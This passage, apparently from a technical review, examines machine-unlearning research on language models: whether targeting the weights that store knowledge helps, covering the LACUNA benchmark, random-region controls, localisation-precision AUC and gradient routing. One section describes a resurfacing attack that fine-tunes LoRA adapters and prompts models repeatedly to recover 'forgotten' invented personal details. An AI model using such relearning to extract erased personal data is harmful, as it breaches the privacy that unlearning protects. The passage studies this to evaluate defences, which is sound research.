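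Training on the forget set had changed only the vectors in the true region, so restoring their earlier values would have recreated the reference model exactly. The unlearning methods evidently didn't find this solution. To guide the methods more closely, Lee and colleagues trained the models to match the reference model's MLP outputs at every layer. Changing the random region reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true one.

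This is good evidence that other weights can compensate for the stored knowledge, but suppression also works by compensation. In the random-region runs, the vectors that stored what the model had learned about the authors were frozen, so unlearning didn't change them. Lee and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, and their scores can't show whether the knowledge was easier to recover in those runs.

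### Random choices against published methods

Before the controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues had compared three published ways of choosing where to unlearn with a random choice. These models had learned the authors in the ordinary way, without a restriction to certain weights. Besides the activation method, they tested two that use gradients:

- MemFlex picks places where the gradient for the forget data is large and points in a different direction from the gradient for the retain data.
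- WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting, and subtracts an estimate of how far changing it would interfere with retained knowledge.

Each method selected about 10% of the value vectors, and NPO then changed only those.

| Choice of vectors | AUES, Llama | AUES, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

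The random choice also had the best MU95 score on both models. On Llama, its lead over WAGLE in AUES is too small to mean much. WAGLE normally scores individual weights and MemFlex scores LoRA modules, so the researchers had to adapt both to value vectors, and the original versions might do better. Still, none of these methods clearly beat a random choice, as they should if they need extra computation.

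### How LACUNA plants personal details

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test whether unlearning methods change the right weights. It consists of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, that have learned personal details of invented people. The researchers divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the maskable weights, with no overlap between groups. The maskable weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks.

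They then continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. If $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 for weights that belong to group $g$ and 0 for all others, a text about someone in that group changes weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i^{(g)}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ordinary text updates every weight. Earlier injections, such as those by Chang and colleagues, used no ordinary text and worked with whole neurons instead of single weights. Masks of 1% or 2% turned out to be too small for the models to memorise the details reliably.

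Three of the groups supply the forget set, so the forget mask covers 15% of the maskable weights. The other three supply the retain set. The released test set has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence).

### Localisation precision as an area under a curve

LACUNA measures localisation precision with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside it, with ties counting as half. In the simplest version, a weight's score $s$ is the size of its change during unlearning:

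$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose that a model has five weights, two inside the mask and three outside. The table shows three possible updates.

| Update | Changes inside the mask | Changes outside the mask | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

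There are six ways to pair a weight inside the mask with one outside. Under update A, the inside weight changed more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6. Update B changes all the weights equally, so it scores 0.5. Doubling every change would leave all three scores the same, so the measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the update.

Update C changed nothing outside the mask, but it scores lower than A because one of its target weights also didn't change, which ties it with the three outside. In a large model, an update that changed 3% of the target weights and nothing else would score only 0.515. A low AUC can therefore mean that an update is scattered over the wrong weights, or that it is confined to the target weights but changes very few of them.

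This matters most for AlphaEdit, which changes only the MLP output matrices in five layers, and for MemFlex, which changes only selected modules. Boglioni and colleagues checked this by computing the AUC within the parts that each method could change, and the scores didn't improve. They also tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported whichever gave the highest AUC. One scoring method measured whether unlearning had reversed the change in a weight from when the model learned the details.

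### Precision and forgetting in LACUNA

The researchers tested three unlearning methods and an "oracle", which receives the forget mask and applies gradient difference only to the weights in that mask. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Memorisation is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

| Method | Memorisation, forget set | Memorisation, retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | Localisation precision |
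|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the model's answers, but its changes hardly favoured the weights that had learned them. Its precision was between 0.512 and 0.516 for every kind of detail in both models.

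The oracle can't change any weight outside the mask, so it would score 1 if it changed every weight inside it. We would expect a score of 0.915 if about 17% of the target weights showed no change, perhaps because of rounding.

The oracle also has an advantage in the retain test. All the people in the retain set belong to groups with other masks, so the oracle never changes the weights that store their details. The weights in the forget mask also store details of people who are not in the forget set, and LACUNA doesn't test whether the oracle damages those details.

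### The resurfacing attack

To see whether the details could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of invented people, whose details the models had also memorised. They prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details it output at least once. As in a split-set test, any forgotten detail a model outputs must come from the unlearned weights or a lucky guess.

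For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex models revealed a large part of the forget set, SimNPO models revealed less, and the oracle models revealed the least. The researchers take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge instead of hiding it.

The other details support this less clearly. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its precision was almost the same as for email addresses. The attack recovered no phone numbers from the 7-billion-weight model after unlearning with MemFlex, which had a precision of 0.500, so high precision is not necessary to resist this attack. General damage may account for part of SimNPO's resistance in the larger model, where it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points. The oracle lowered them by at most 1.5 points.

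The attack is also fairly weak. It follows the procedure that first taught the models to answer questions, training small LoRA adapters in only the last two layers. This can recover details that earlier layers still pass on, but it can't repair those layers. An attacker who fine-tuned the whole model might recover more, including from the oracle's models.

The oracle also differs from SimNPO in both its objective and the weights it is allowed to change, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size. Boglioni and colleagues don't report this control, which was the central comparison in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

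### Finding the storage site without finding the better update

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by changing either the model's own weights or an added LoRA module. They then tested whether a localisation score could identify which of the two held each fact. The score achieved an AUC of 0.981 and ordered 17 of 18 pairs correctly.

They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, once through the model's own weights and once through LoRA, changing about 6 million weights each time. They scored each run as the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other behaviour. LoRA scored higher for 35 of the 36 facts. Unlearning a fact in the place that stored it scored higher in only 17 cases, or 47%.

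The figure of 17 follows almost automatically from LoRA's near-total success, so it is weak evidence that the storage site predicts success no better than a coin toss. If each of the two places held 18 facts, as the 18 pairs suggest, and LoRA won 35 times, then the storage site and the better update can match only 17 or 19 times. The experiment mainly shows that one kind of update worked better than the other wherever the fact was stored. It doesn't test whether choosing the right weights helps when the kind of update stays the same.

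The AUC of 0.981 isn't comparable with the values from LACUNA either, because Qian and colleagues tested which of two places held a fact, while LACUNA tests which of billions of individual weights an unlearning method changed.

### Choosing weights by their predicted effect

Instead of looking for the storage site, Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what the planned update would do. For a group of weights $g$, they use gradients to predict how much the first step of unlearning would increase forgetting ($F_g$), harm the retain set ($R_g$), harm other protected behaviour ($P_g$) and disturb neutral text ($N_g$). The group's score is

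$$s(g) = \frac{F_g - \max(R_g, P_g, 0)}{|N_g| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The best weights under this score depend heavily on the objective. On facts from TOFU, the sets chosen for NPO and SimNPO had only about a quarter of their members in common. No single map of where a model stores its knowledge could give both answers.

They compared this approach with ten other ways of choosing columns of the MLP output matrices, where each column is one neuron's value vector. On TOFU, choosing columns at random came third among the ten. It trailed their full method by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO, and beat MemFlex and WAGLE, much as Lee and colleagues had found.

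On LACUNA's larger model, the random choice came ninth of ten with NPO, scoring 5.11 against 6.54 for the best method, and last with SimNPO. LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random, so every column should contain about the same share of the forget mask. In a column of 4,096 weights, 614 would belong to the mask, give or take a few dozen. No choice of columns can therefore be much more precise than any other in LACUNA's sense. The better methods must have succeeded for a reason other than locating the knowledge, perhaps because they picked neurons that were more active on the forget set.

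### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The three controlled experiments differ in what they compared and in when they measured the outcome.

| Experiment | Updates compared | Outcome | Did it help to target the storage site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The same method in the true region and in a random one | Forgetting against utility, straight after unlearning | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Gradient difference inside the mask, and other methods elsewhere | Details revealed after further training | For email addresses, but not for phone or licence numbers |
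| Qian and colleagues | LoRA and the model's own weights | Forgetting minus damage, straight after unlearning | No |

The results are compatible if the choice of weights to update barely affects what a model answers but somewhat affects how easily the old answers return. An update outside the storage site may override the stored knowledge without removing it. Guo and colleagues compared locations in models with natural knowledge and also found that the amount of knowledge recovered by relearning differed between locations.

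This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The clearest test would be to take the models that Lee and colleagues unlearned in the true and random regions, match them on forgetting and utility, and run a split-set relearning test on both. If the random-region models recovered more of the unlearned knowledge, location would matter for lasting removal even though it doesn't matter for the immediate result.

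Some of the disagreement could also come from the difference in size between value vectors and single weights. A value vector has a recognisable role in the network, but a random scatter of single weights does not, so an unlearning method that could find whole neurons might still score close to 0.5 in LACUNA. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the details about equally well. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. Measuring precision with both kinds of mask would show how much the low scores depend on this choice.

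### Whether injected knowledge resembles natural knowledge

All these experiments also assume that knowledge trained into chosen weights behaves like knowledge acquired through ordinary training, which may not hold. Ordinary training can change whichever weights reduce the loss fastest, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. When most weights are frozen, all the learning must happen in the rest, so the model may store the knowledge in an unusual form. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models in which all weights were trainable. They chose a region of 10% partly because training it worked about as well as training the whole model.

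LACUNA is closer to ordinary pretraining because it mixes the personal details with other text. But text about the invented people made up about 44% of the mixture (3.4 of 7.7 billion tokens), whereas a real person's phone number might appear on a handful of web pages. Deeb and Roger's results are another reason for caution, because they suggest that fine-tuned facts can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

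The location is also less certain than the term "ground truth" suggests. The mask shows which weights changed when the model learned a detail, but to produce that detail the model also needs weights outside the mask to recognise the person's name and turn the result into text. Damaging those weights could also block the answer while leaving the information specific to that person inside the mask.

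### Confining knowledge from the start

A developer who can choose where a model learns something may not need to search for it later. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) train a model so that chosen material mainly changes one part of the network, then delete that part. LACUNA's masked training adapts this idea.

Gradient routing changes how a model learns from chosen material. When the model processes that material during training, the developer multiplies the gradients that flow back through certain activations by a mask. This doesn't change the model's predictions at that step. If two neurons have gradients of 0.4 and −0.2 on a token and the mask is (0, 1), only the second neuron learns from that token.

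The researchers use this for unlearning by adding extra neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch while directing the forget data to the added neurons, and then deleting those neurons. A short round of training on retain data repairs some of the damage.

They first tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When they labelled every such story, leaving them all out of the training data gave the most lasting removal. After retraining on 64 forest stories, gradient routing did about as well as RMU once they corrected for its general loss of performance.

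When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining. Filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training data, and the model learns about forests from them. Cloud and colleagues suggest that with gradient routing, the extra neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and then help to predict the unlabelled ones too, so the rest of the network learns less about the topic. They call this absorption.

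Two other results support this explanation. Directing only the token "California" to one number in a model's hidden activation also caused that number to become associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related tokens. A competing design, which did not use the removable part to process unlabelled stories, failed to unlearn the topic unless every forest story had a label.

A larger test used a model with 700 million weights. The researchers directed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion at first harmed general text more than virology text. After 32 steps of repair on general text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on virology text and 0.032 on general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the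 measurement only reduced the virology increase to 0.171, so the model had lost more than those words.

An increase of 0.182 in loss corresponds to about 20% higher perplexity, compared with 3% for the general text. The difference is clear, but it doesn't show that the model knew nothing about virology. Measuring how large the increase would be in that case requires a model trained without any virology text, and the researchers don't report one at this size.

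Gradient routing also weakens performance outside the target topic. In the children's stories, the loss on retained text grew as the researchers routed more data. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers agreed that this version hurt performance a lot, and said that masking the gradients of individual weights worked much better. A later variant does this by setting selected gradients to zero, so that text on the target topic updates only the weights reserved for that topic. Every version requires the developer to choose the topic before training, so none can remove a fact that becomes a problem only after training.
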